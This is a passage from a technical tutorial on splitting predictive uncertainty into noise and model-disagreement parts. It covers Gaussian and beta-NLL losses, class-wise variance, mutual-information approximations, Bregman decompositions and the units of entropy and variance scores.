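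$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\sigma_t^2+\mu_t^2\right) - \bar\mu^2$$

The average of the μ_t² minus μ̄² is the between-pass variance, so

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(y)}_{\text{predictive variance}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2}_{\text{average noise variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{between-pass variance}}$$

This is the *law of total variance*. It holds exactly for the mixture, whatever the shape of the individual distributions. Gal's formula is the special case in which every σ_t² equals 1/τ. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* labels the first term aleatoric and the second epistemic. This is the usual interpretation, and it matches the one in which expected entropy is aleatoric and mutual information is epistemic.

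For example, suppose five passes on one input give these outputs:

| Pass | Mean | Noise variance | Squared distance from the average mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The predictive variance is 4 + 2 = 6, so the standard deviation is √6, or about 2.45. The sum of the two standard deviations, 2 + 1.41 = 3.41, has no meaning here. Some software divides the sum of squared distances by T − 1 instead of T to correct for the small number of passes, which raises the variance across passes from 2 to 2.5 and the total to 6.5.

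If the labels are right, the example also shows how far more data could reduce the uncertainty. Removing all disagreement between the passes would lower the standard deviation only from 2.45 to 2. If the five noise variances had averaged 1 and the between-pass variance had been 5, the total would have been the same, but more data could have lowered the standard deviation to 1.

Gal's thesis has a slip in its formula for input-dependent noise. The network outputs a precision, the inverse of the noise variance. The formula should average the inverse precisions, as the text correctly describes, but the printed version averages the precisions themselves. In the example, this would add 0.26 instead of 4, for a total of 2.26.

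### Learning the noise variance from the errors

Learning the noise variance from ordinary training examples goes back to Nix and Weigend's *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (1994), which gave a network a second output unit for the variance. Kendall and Gal later combined this output with dropout passes to get both terms of the predictive variance.

The loss for such a network, log σ²/2 + (y − μ)²/(2σ²), is the *Gaussian negative log-likelihood*, or Gaussian NLL: up to a constant, minus the logarithm of the probability density that the predicted bell curve gives to the true value. Training adjusts each output according to the slope of the loss:

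$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

The second slope is zero when σ² equals the squared error, so the variance output in effect learns to predict squared errors, as Nix and Weigend observe. Because the variance must stay positive, they pass this output through an exponential function. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), and add a minimum variance of about one millionth to prevent division by zero in the loss.

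Squared errors have causes besides noise, however. Nix and Weigend tested their method on measurements of a laser's intensity, whose only known noise was a rounding error of at most 0.5. The predicted standard deviation reached 6.92 on some inputs because the network fitted those parts of the series badly. They therefore treat the learned variance as the sum of the noise and the model's misfit. Calling all of this variance aleatoric overstates the noise wherever the network fits poorly.

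The learned variance can also be too small. *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019) gives an example in which the network fits the mean almost perfectly within the training data but strongly underestimates the variance there. The variance also fails to grow outside the training data, where the mean predictions become poor. There are no training errors in those regions to fit the variance output to, so only the between-pass variance can indicate that an input is unfamiliar.

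### How the loss can neglect poorly fitted points

*Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (2018) points out that a network can lower this loss either by improving its predicted mean or by predicting a high variance where large errors are likely. Raising the variance also makes the mean harder to improve later, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the mean is the error divided by σ².

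This weighting is useful when the variance reflects real noise. Noisy points then have less influence on the predicted mean, so the network can fit the less noisy regions more closely. Nix and Weigend tested this on an artificial curve whose noise varied along its length. On fresh data, the weighting reduced the squared error, as a fraction of the outcomes' total variance, from 0.593 to 0.570. Because of the noise, predicting with the true curve would still have given an error of 0.563.

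The trouble is that early in training, a large error may only mean that the network has not learned that region yet. Nix and Weigend saw that the loss then treats the region as noisy and gives it little further weight, so training often gets stuck in a poor solution. They avoided this by training in three phases:

1. Train the mean alone on half of the data with ordinary squared error, using the other half to decide when to stop.
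2. Freeze the mean and train the variance output on the other half, where overfitting has not made the errors artificially small.
3. Divide the data afresh and train everything together with the full loss.

Later work often skipped the first two phases and trained the mean and variance together from the start. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can leave the mean poorly fitted. The data came from a sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained with squared error fitted the curve within 100,000 updates, but one trained with Gaussian NLL still had part of the curve badly wrong after ten million.

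The network first fit roughly the best straight line and set its variance to match the errors. Errors above and below the line balanced, so there was little pressure to change the fit. Eventually the network began to fit one part of the curve, its variance there shrank, and those points gained influence on training. Points elsewhere lost influence in comparison, until training behaved as if it sampled them about a hundred times less often than it should.

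The same thing happened in a more practical task, predicting how an object moves when a simulated agent acts on it. The network predicted a high variance for some examples, and these had little effect on its training. Seitzer and colleagues found that they were the most important examples, because they captured the physical interactions.

When the members of a regression ensemble fit poorly, the split counts ignorance as noise, as it does for a badly trained ensemble of classifiers. The learned variance includes error from the part of the function the members haven't learned, and members with similar poor fits show little between-pass variance.

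### What beta-NLL changes

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β), where β is a number between 0 and 1:

$$L_\beta = \lfloor \sigma^{2\beta} \rfloor \left( \frac{\log\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} \right)$$

The brackets mark a *stop-gradient*, which means training treats the factor as a fixed number when computing gradients. Without it, at β = 1, the factor would cancel the σ² under the squared error, and the loss would be lowest at σ² = 1/e, about 0.37, whatever the size of the errors. With the stop-gradient, the best variance is still the average squared error.

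The slope for the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ^(2−2β), so β controls how strongly the variance reduces a point's influence. The table compares a well-fitted point (error 0.01) with a poorly fitted one (error 0.28, typical for a straight line through the sine wave). In both cases σ equals the error.

| β | Pull of the well-fitted point on the mean | Pull of the poorly fitted point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary Gaussian NLL) | 100 | 3.6 |
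| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (same as squared error) | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5, which solved the sine problem across a range of network sizes and learning rates. They also advise monitoring training with the ordinary Gaussian NLL, because the weighted loss does not reflect the model's quality.

On larger tasks, β-NLL consistently improved the mean, but not always the variance. The next table gives the root-mean-square error (lower is better) and the log-likelihood (higher is better). The log-likelihood depends on the accuracy of both the mean and the variance.

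| Task | Error, β = 0 | Error, β = 0.5 | Error, squared-error loss | Log-likelihood, β = 0 | Log-likelihood, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sliding object | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0068 | 7.97 | 9.28 |
| robot arm moving an object | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00103 | 18.72 | 24.68 |
| depth from photographs | 0.3854 | 0.3789 | 0.3776 | −4.52 | −7.50 |

In the depth task, the mean improved slightly but the log-likelihood got clearly worse, so a better mean alone is not enough for someone who wants to use the predictive variance. Losses based on Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, generally gave better likelihoods than β-NLL but less accurate means. Seitzer and colleagues conclude that no loss suits every task, because the right choice depends on whether the hard examples are outliers or the ones that matter most.

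### Newer work on the training problem

Recent studies differ on how common this failure is. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, trained large networks to predict properties of molecules, people's ages from photographs, and quantities in two tabular datasets. They mostly did not see the failure. When training continued until the mean stopped improving, Gaussian NLL, β-NLL and other losses all gave similar errors. They suspect that other researchers stopped training when the likelihood on held-out data was best, before the mean had converged.

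That explanation does not fit the sine example, where ten million updates were not enough. Network size may explain more of the difference. Jordahn and colleagues studied networks large enough to fit every training point, and Seitzer and colleagues found that the problem tended to ease as networks grew. The failure also occurs only when the noise is small compared with the errors in the unlearned regions, as in the sine wave. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) still treats the failure as a problem in *imbalanced regression*, where some ranges of the outcome have few training examples. It derives the same effect, in which a large variance suppresses the mean.

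A different problem, which matters more for predictive variance, arises when a large network fits every training point, including the noise. Its training errors go to zero, and so does the learned variance, leaving a predictive variance little larger than the between-pass variance. Jordahn and colleagues found that the collapsed variances often still ranked inputs correctly, so multiplying them all by one factor, fitted on held-out data, restored the scale. Without this step, the likelihoods were extremely poor.

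Their own method resembles the second phase of Nix and Weigend. They train the mean with squared error, freeze the network, and fit linear variance outputs to its intermediate layers on held-out data. For one molecular energy, this gave a negative log-likelihood of −3.46 (lower is better), compared with −2.98 for the best method that trained mean and variance together. On another molecular target, fitting the variance on 200 held-out examples, about 0.2% of the training set, was enough to beat the joint methods. But β-NLL did better on California house prices, with 0.434 against 0.519.

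Other remedies change how the mean and variance interact during joint training. *CAAL* (2026), a paper on atmospheric data, compares its own loss with three established ones, including β-NLL and the "faithful" loss. The faithful loss trains the mean with squared error and prevents the variance loss from changing the mean or the layers they share. Because those layers are trained only to predict the mean, they may discard input features that affect only the noise. On several molecular targets in Jordahn and colleagues' tests, the faithful loss gave worse likelihoods than a constant variance.

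The third alternative is the *natural parameterisation*, in which the network outputs μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²) instead of μ and σ². The slope for the first output is then μ − y, without division by the variance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) uses it to make training more stable. But *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a particle physics paper, finds that it can reduce accuracy when the data contains no noise, and suggests that it may help only when noise varies across the training set.

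A simpler precaution, suggested by *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025), is to keep log σ² within a fixed range or apply mild weight decay to the variance output, to stop the variance from growing too large early on. The design of the network matters too. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (2025), which predicts how much radio signals weaken on their way to a receiver, trained each of three designs 60 times. The standard deviation of the validation loss across runs was 0.21 with separate networks for the mean and the variance but 0.02 with shared layers, which also had a slightly lower average loss.

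### What a single variance hides

Even with accurate means and noise variances, the predictive variance does not describe the shape of the predictive distribution. Suppose two passes predict −3 and +3, each with a noise variance of 1. The average noise variance is 1 and the between-pass variance is 9, for a total of 10. A single broad bell curve centred on 0 can have the same mean and the same variance of 10. But the two make very different predictions about outcomes near zero:

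| Predictive distribution | Mean | Variance | Chance of an outcome between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| two passes, at −3 and +3 | 0 | 10 | 2.3% |
| one broad bell curve | 0 | 10 | 24.8% |

The average prediction of the two passes is 0, which is unlikely under both. If the predictions were steering angles, one passing an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, steering at the average angle would lead straight into the obstacle.

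The split into two parts separates these cases, since the single bell curve has no between-pass variance, but it does not separate all cases. Four passes with means of −4.24, 0, 0 and 4.24 and a noise variance of 1 also have a total variance of 1 + 9 = 10, but their chance of an outcome between −1 and 1 is 34%. Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues (2020) note in *Regression Prior Networks* that the variance-based split uses only first and second moments (averages of the outcome and of its square). It therefore gives the same result for any two sets of passes that match in those respects.

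Losing the distribution's shape can also make prediction intervals wider than necessary. The usual 95% interval for a bell curve with a variance of 10 runs from −6.2 to 6.2. For the passes at −3 and +3, this interval contains 99.9% of the probability and includes a wide middle region where outcomes are rare. Two separate intervals, each extending 1.96 either side of a pass's mean, would contain at least 95% with a combined length of 7.8 instead of 12.4.

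Replacing the mixture with one bell curve is nonetheless common. Valdenegro-Toro explains that reporting the full mixture makes the uncertainty harder to interpret. The replacement loses little when the passes cluster around one value, but if they form separate groups, it is better to keep every μ_t and σ_t² and compute probabilities from the mixture. Gal does this when measuring how well a dropout network predicts held-out outcomes, by averaging the probability density over the passes before taking the logarithm.

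Malinin and colleagues describe the same problem in training a single network to imitate an ensemble, which saves computation. If the new network outputs only one bell curve, it spreads that curve across all the members' predictions, which can harm its accuracy and uncertainty estimates. Some earlier work solves this by having the network output a separate bell curve for each member. Malinin and colleagues instead train it to output a distribution over means and variances, which represents the overall spread of the ensemble without copying each member.

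## Variance of class probabilities and how it relates to mutual information

The law of total variance applies to numbers, but class labels are not numbers. Suppose a classifier chooses between cat, dog and horse, coded as 1, 2 and 3. A prediction split evenly between cat and dog has a variance of 0.25, while one split evenly between cat and horse has a variance of 1. Swapping the codes for dog and horse swaps these variances, although the predictions haven't changed. Entropy avoids this problem because it depends only on the probabilities. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2023) makes variance usable by applying it to one class at a time.

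### One yes-or-no question per class

For a given class, let the outcome be 1 if the label is that class and 0 if it isn't. This outcome is a number, so it has a variance. If the class has probability p, the mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p), which is zero when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. The law of total variance then gives, for class k,

$$\underbrace{\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,k}(1-p_{t,k})}_{\text{noise part}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_{t,k}-\bar p_k)^2}_{\text{between-pass variance}}$$

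Unlike a regression network, a classifier needs no extra output for the noise, because the probability alone determines it. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) treats the noise part as aleatoric and the between-pass variance as epistemic. Summing each column over the classes gives a score for the whole prediction. The table does this for two passes, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1).

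| Class | Average probability | Total | Noise part | Between-pass variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| dog | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| horse | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| sum | | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The passes disagree about cat and dog but agree about horse, which a single score for the whole prediction would hide. In the 2024 paper, Sale and colleagues trained an ensemble to recognise types of cancer on body scans. For one patient, both parts were low for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma. They suggest that a doctor could then label more scans of only those two cancers. Entropy can also be computed class by class, but the sum over classes is not the ordinary predictive entropy. With two classes, the sum is exactly twice as large.

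Variance also has a computational advantage when there isn't enough compute to run many passes. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) applies the label-wise split to large language models using a single network. It approximates the probability of an answer as a linear function of the weights, so the variance depends only on the gradient and on how uncertain the weights are. It also assumes that all weights are independent and equally uncertain, which makes the variance proportional to the squared length of the gradient. The noise part is p(1 − p) at the network's ordinary output. Since the overall scale of the weight uncertainty is unknown, the gradient score can rank inputs but is not in the same units as the noise part. On one set of questions, the two scores combined ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain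 than a correct one with probability 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. On another set, they did little better than guessing.

### The Brier score

The sum over classes can be interpreted using the *Brier score*, a common measure of how good a probability forecast is. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the actual class and 0 elsewhere. For the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), it is 0.14 if the label is cat, 1.14 if it is dog and 1.34 if it is horse. If the labels really follow this prediction, the average score is 0.7 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 1.14 + 0.1 × 1.34 = 0.46, which equals the sum of p(1 − p) over the three classes.

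A forecaster believes that one of the two passes in the table is right but doesn't know which. The best forecast is the average of the two passes, with an expected Brier score of 0.58. If the forecaster learns which pass is right and uses its probabilities instead, the expected score falls to 0.50. The difference of 0.08 is the summed between-pass variance, so this variance measures how much learning which pass is right would improve the expected score.

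With two classes, a common variant of the Brier score counts only one of them, which halves every term. If two forward passes give a class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the split is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16 when one class is counted and 0.50 = 0.18 + 0.32 when both are.

### Ordered classes

Some classes have a natural order, such as the stages of a disease. With stages 1 to 5, a prediction split evenly between 1 and 5 seems more uncertain than one split evenly between 1 and 2, but the label-wise total is 0.5 for both. Taking the variance of the stage numbers would distinguish them, though this assumes equal steps between neighbouring stages. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2025) instead uses a series of yes-or-no questions, whether the label exceeds 1, whether it exceeds 2, and so on, and adds up the variances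 of the answers. Each evenly split answer contributes 0.25, so the total is 1 for the split between 1 and 5, where all four answers are uncertain, and 0.25 for the split between 1 and 2, where only the first is.

Haas and Hüllermeier compared six measures on 23 datasets, using ensembles of decision-tree models. The measures that took distance between classes into account were significantly better at flagging predictions far from the true class. They found no significant difference between these measures and the others at flagging wrong predictions regardless of distance.

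### Variance before and after the softmax

Another option is to take the variance of the *logits*, the raw scores that enter the softmax. With two classes, the probability depends only on the gap between the two logits and equals 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). If two passes on one input give gaps of 10 and 20, the probabilities are 0.99995 and 0.999999998, so the variance is 25 in the gap but only about 0.0000000005 in the probability. If two passes on another input give gaps of −1 and 1, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73, so the variance is 1 in the gap and 0.053 in the probability. The two measures therefore rank these inputs in opposite orders.

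*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2023), a review of medical uses, favours the variance of the logits as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, arguing that it is more independent of aleatoric uncertainty than the variance of the probabilities. The review illustrates how the variance of the probabilities shrinks as the average logits move apart, so a confident prediction lowers both the epistemic and the aleatoric scores.

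Whether to use the variance of the probabilities or the variance of the logit gap depends on the purpose. For deciding whether to trust a label, the difference between gaps of 10 and 20 hardly matters, because it only lowers the chance of error from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 485 million. For spotting unfamiliar inputs, it may matter a lot. Hein and colleagues showed that the logits of a ReLU network can grow without limit far from the training data. If every pass favours the same class there, the variance of the probabilities tends to zero, while the variance of the gap can keep growing.

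Variance in logit space should be computed on the differences between logits rather than on each logit separately, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. For instance, two passes with logits (2, 0) and (12, 10) make identical predictions, yet each logit has a variance of 25.

Kendall and Gal's classifier outputs a mean and a variance for each logit, draws many samples from the resulting Gaussians, and averages their softmax outputs. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) uses this design to separate the two kinds of uncertainty as in regression, but reports that they add up only for the logits. The entropies computed from the two parts after the softmax do not sum to the predictive entropy. Valdenegro-Toro recommends the same design, arguing that there is no direct way to separate the two kinds in classification.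 But the entropy split and the label-wise split both work directly on class probabilities and are exact.

### Approximating mutual information by a variance

Mutual information, the part of predictive entropy due to disagreement between passes, is closely related to the variance of the probabilities. With two classes, let p_t be the probability of the first class in pass t, let m be its average over passes, and let h(p) be the entropy of (p, 1 − p). Near m, a parabola approximates the entropy curve:

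$$h(p_t) \approx h(m) + h'(m)(p_t-m) - \frac{(p_t-m)^2}{2m(1-m)}$$

The last term comes from the curve's second derivative, −1/[m(1 − m)]. Averaging over the passes removes the term with h′(m), because the deviations from the average cancel out. Mutual information is h(m) minus the average of h(p_t), so

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{2m(1-m)}$$

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) derives the corresponding formula for more classes: half the sum of Var(p_k)/p̄_k over the classes.

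Smith and Gal had found a simpler link in 2018. Other researchers were using the variance of softmax probabilities to detect adversarial examples without much theory, and Smith and Gal wanted to explain why it worked. They replaced log p by p − 1 in the formula for mutual information. Each class then contributes the average of p² minus the square of the average p, which is the variance of p. The result is an unweighted sum of the variances, without the division by p̄_k. With two classes, the weighted and unweighted versions agree at m = 0.5. But the replacement is accurate only for probabilities near 1, so the unweighted sum is much too small when one class is rare.

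### Exact bounds and the effect of location

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, prove limits that hold however far apart the passes are. If every pass gives the first of two classes a probability between ε and 1 − ε, then

$$2\,\mathrm{Var}(p) \;\le\; \text{mutual information} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The bounds come from the curvature of the entropy function, which has magnitude 1/[p(1 − p)]. This magnitude is smallest at p = 0.5, where it equals 4, and grows as p approaches 0 or 1. The lower bound is the variance times half the smallest curvature, and the upper bound is the variance times half the largest.

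If two passes give a class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, the variance is 0.16 and ε is 0.1. The mutual information is 0.368 nats, between the lower bound of 0.32 and the upper bound of 0.16/0.18 = 0.889. The approximation also gives 0.32, which is 13% too low. For passes that give 0 and 1, the approximation gives 0.5 instead of 0.693.

The same variance can correspond to very different amounts of mutual information, depending on where the probabilities lie. The table compares four pairs of passes and also includes the variance of the logit gap.

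| Probability of class 1 in the two passes | Variance of the probability | Mutual information (nats) | Variance of the logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.368 | 4.8 |
| 0.46, 0.54 | 0.0016 | 0.0032 | 0.026 |
| 0.91, 0.99 | 0.0016 | 0.0192 | 1.3 |
| 0.99995, 0.999999998 | 0.0000000005 | 0.000016 | 25 |

The two probabilities differ by 0.08 in both the second pair (0.46 and 0.54) and the third (0.91 and 0.99), so the pairs have equal variance, but the mutual information of the third is six times as large. The probability of the other class changes only from 0.54 to 0.46 in the second pair, while in the third it falls from 0.09 to 0.01, a factor of nine. Mutual information depends on ratios of probabilities as well as differences, so it is larger for the third pair. The variance of the logit gap weights changes near 0 and 1 even more heavily, and it is highest for the last pair.

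For less extreme probabilities, mutual information depends little on their location. Alamri and colleagues take probabilities spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85 and shift them down to between 0.3 and 0.7, which lowers the mutual information only from 0.030 to 0.027. Researchers disagree about whether a measure of ignorance should depend on location at all.

In practice, the two measures often give similar results. Sale and colleagues used ensembles of five networks to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The table shows the probability that an unfamiliar image scores higher than a familiar one.

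| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Summed between-pass variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| clothing | handwritten digits | 0.882 | 0.895 |
| clothing | Japanese characters | 0.959 | 0.969 |
| animals and vehicles | house numbers | 0.761 | 0.760 |

Mutual information did slightly better for the networks trained on clothing, but there was practically no difference for the house numbers. The gaps were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, except perhaps for the Japanese characters.

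### Giving rare classes more weight

The average probability of a class matters more when that class is both rare and important. The variance of a class probability cannot exceed p̄_k(1 − p̄_k), so a class with an average probability of 0.01 has a variance of at most 0.0099, however much the passes disagree. Toure and Stephens therefore score each class by its term in the approximation, Var(p_k)/(2p̄_k). Suppose two passes assign probabilities of 0 and 0.04 to a rare class, and 0.48 and 0.52 to a common one. Both classes have a variance of 0.0004, but the score is 0.01 for the rare class and 0.0004 for the common one.

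They tested this on photographs of the retina with four grades of diabetic eye disease, two of which need treatment. The system could refer its most uncertain cases to a doctor. They measured the share of cases needing treatment that the system kept and wrongly classed as safe, averaged over all referral rates. With 30 passes of a Bayesian network, the share was 0.606 when the system used the larger variance of the two serious grades, but 0.285 when it used the larger weighted score. Mutual information, which does not single out the serious grades, gave 0.436.

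The weighted score lost nearly all of its advantage over mutual information when the passes came from MC dropout. Its result rose to 0.419, compared with 0.425 for mutual information. Toure and Stephens attribute this to skewed probabilities for the serious grades, which make the approximation less accurate.

They propose a check for this problem, the size of the next term in the expansion relative to the variance term:

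$$\rho_k = \frac{\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (p_{t,k}-\bar p_k)^3\right|}{3\,\bar p_k\,\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}$$

A value of ρ above 0.3 counts as a warning. In the main retina test, the check passed for over 94% of cases in the safe grades but only 63% in the most serious grade. The summed scores still had a correlation of 0.988 with exact mutual information. However, the check detects only skewness. When forward passes are split evenly between probabilities of 0 and 1, ρ is zero because they are symmetric around 0.5, but the approximation is 28% too low.

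Mutual information can be divided between classes without approximation. Each class's exact share is the average of p_{t,k} log(p_{t,k}/p̄_k) over the passes, and the shares add up to the total. Toure and Stephens prefer their own score because the exact share can still be small for a rare class. However, their score divides by p̄_k, which inflates the contributions of all the unlikely classes when there are many classes. On a dataset with 100 classes, their scores summed to 1.17 times the mutual information for one Bayesian network and 1.89 times for MC dropout.

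### One law under two losses

The approximation suggests that mutual information is a kind of variance. Alamri and colleagues prove that this is exactly true for a suitable measure of distance. Their theorem shows that the entropy split and the variance split are both the law of total variance, applied with different losses.

We can write the actual label as a probability vector e_y, with 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere. A loss measures a distance d from this vector to the prediction. For the Brier score, d is the squared distance. For the log loss, which is −log of the probability given to the actual class, d is the KL divergence. If labels are drawn from the predicted distribution, the prediction is their mean, so the average loss measures how widely they scatter around their mean, like a variance. This average is the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes for the Brier score and Shannon entropy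 for the log loss.

The second step is to draw a label as in the regression case, by first picking a pass at random and then drawing from its probabilities. The average distance from the label to the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[d(e_y,\bar p)] = \mathbb{E}\,[d(e_y,p_t)] + \mathbb{E}\,[d(p_t,\bar p)]$$

For squared distance, expanding the square around p_t also produces a cross term containing e_y − p_t. It averages to zero because the labels drawn from pass t have p_t as their mean. The same cancellation happens for any *Bregman divergence*, a distance defined by a convex function φ:

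$$d(u,v) = \phi(u) - \phi(v) - \nabla\phi(v)\cdot(u-v)$$

This is the height of φ at u above the tangent drawn at v. If φ is the sum of the squared probabilities, d is the squared distance, and if φ is minus the entropy, d is the KL divergence. The table compares the results, including the values for passes at 0.9 and 0.1.

| Part of the law | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| total | predictive entropy: 0.693 | sum of p̄_k(1 − p̄_k): 0.50 |
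| average within a pass | expected entropy: 0.325 | average sum of p_{t,k}(1 − p_{t,k}): 0.18 |
| between passes | mutual information: 0.368 | summed between-pass variance: 0.32 |

The imagined forecaster's gain from learning the right pass therefore has the same form under both losses, so the choice between entropy and variance depends on how one would penalise a bad forecast. The Brier score never exceeds 2, while the log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual class approaches zero. The theorem also explains why equal differences in probability count equally everywhere under variance but count for more near 0 and 1 under entropy. The sum of squares has constant curvature, while negative entropy curves more sharply near those extremes.

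In regression, squared error gives the usual split of predictive variance into average noise variance and variance between passes. The Gaussian log loss does not fit the theorem, because an outcome known with certainty would correspond to an infinitely narrow Gaussian, which has no finite density. Entropy still splits into two parts, but the noise part is a differential entropy, which can be negative and so cannot be a variance.

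Alamri and colleagues derive both splits from a larger sum with a third term, the distance from the averaged prediction to the true probabilities. Suppose every pass gives a class a probability of 0.9 when the true value is 0.5. The disagreement is zero under both losses, and the noise part is too small. The third term is 0.368 under the log loss and 0.32 under the Brier score. Computing it requires the true probabilities, which users of a network do not have.

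## Units, ranges and comparing one score with another

The same uncertainty score can be high for one task and low for another. A predictive entropy of 0.693 nats is the maximum for a classifier with two classes, but only a tenth of the maximum for one with 1,000 classes. A predictive variance of 0.04 becomes 400 when the target's unit changes from metres to centimetres.

The table gives the range of each measure for C classes and T passes. The last two columns show the effect of changing the logarithm from base e to base 2 and the target's unit from metres to centimetres.

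| Measure | Unit | Minimum | Maximum | Nats to bits | Metres to centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy, expected entropy | nats or bits | 0 | log C | × 1.443 | – |
| Mutual information in classification | nats or bits | 0 | log C or log T, whichever is smaller | × 1.443 | – |
| Between-pass variance of one class's probability | none | 0 | 0.25 | no change | – |
| The same, summed over classes | none | 0 | 1 − 1/C or 1 − 1/T, whichever is smaller | no change | – |
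| Predictive variance and its two parts | target unit squared | 0 | none | no change | × 10,000 |
| Standard deviation | target unit | 0 | none | no change | × 100 |
| Differential entropy | nats or bits | none | none | × 1.443 | + log 100 |
| Mutual information in regression | nats or bits | 0 | log T | × 1.443 | no change |

The maximum entropy of a prediction over C classes is log C, because the KL divergence from the prediction to the uniform distribution is log C − H(p), and a KL divergence cannot be negative. The uniform distribution gives every class a probability of 1/C. The maximum is 0.693 nats for 2 classes, 2.303 for 10 and 6.908 for 1,000.

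Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of equally likely classes. An entropy of 0.693 nats gives 2, however many classes the task has. The amount of doubt is therefore the same in a two-class task and a 1,000-class task, but in the larger task the network has in effect narrowed the options from 1,000 to two.

Regression scores have no such maximum. *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2025) points out that an unbounded target has no counterpart to the uniform distribution over classes. The variance may also not exist. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (Goring, Paoletti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Some Cauchy curves are clearly narrower than others, but none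 has a defined variance. This can affect networks that output a Student's t-distribution, which has no finite variance at two or fewer degrees of freedom.

### Differential entropy

Entropy can still describe such distributions, in the form of differential entropy, which replaces the sum over classes with an integral over outcomes:

$$h(p) = -\int p(y)\,\log p(y)\,dy$$

Here p(y) is a probability density, which can be greater than 1, and the logarithm of a number above 1 is positive, so the differential entropy can be negative. For example, an outcome spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 has a density of 10 throughout that range and an entropy of −log 10, or −2.303 nats.

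For a Gaussian, −log p(y) equals ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). The squared distance from the mean averages σ², so the last term averages ½, and the entropy is

$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$$

A Gaussian prediction with a variance of 0.01 square metres has an entropy of ½ log 0.171, or −0.88 nats. In centimetres, the same prediction has a variance of 100 square centimetres and an entropy of 3.72 nats. The entropy rises by log 100, or 4.605, because the same probability is spread over a range 100 times as wide. This divides the density by 100, which adds log 100 to the negative log density at every point, and entropy is the average of that quantity.

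The sign of a differential entropy therefore depends on the unit. *Negentropy as Diagnostic of Cosmic Density Fields and Dynamical Dark Energy Models* (2026) explains that zero entropy means the distribution has an effective width of one unit. A Gaussian has zero entropy at a standard deviation of 0.242 units and negative entropy below that, although nothing special happens to the prediction where the sign changes.

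Goring and colleagues relate their measure to the exponential of an entropy, e^h, which is never negative. For a Gaussian, e^h is 4.13σ, so it has the target's unit and behaves like a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, e^h is 41.3 centimetres, or 0.413 metres.

Mutual information avoids the problem because it is the difference between two differential entropies, and a change of unit shifts both by the same amount. It is also never negative, even when both entropies are negative. *Uncertainty functionals revisited* (2026) makes this point about the expected reduction in entropy from any experiment.

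### Estimating the entropy of a mixture

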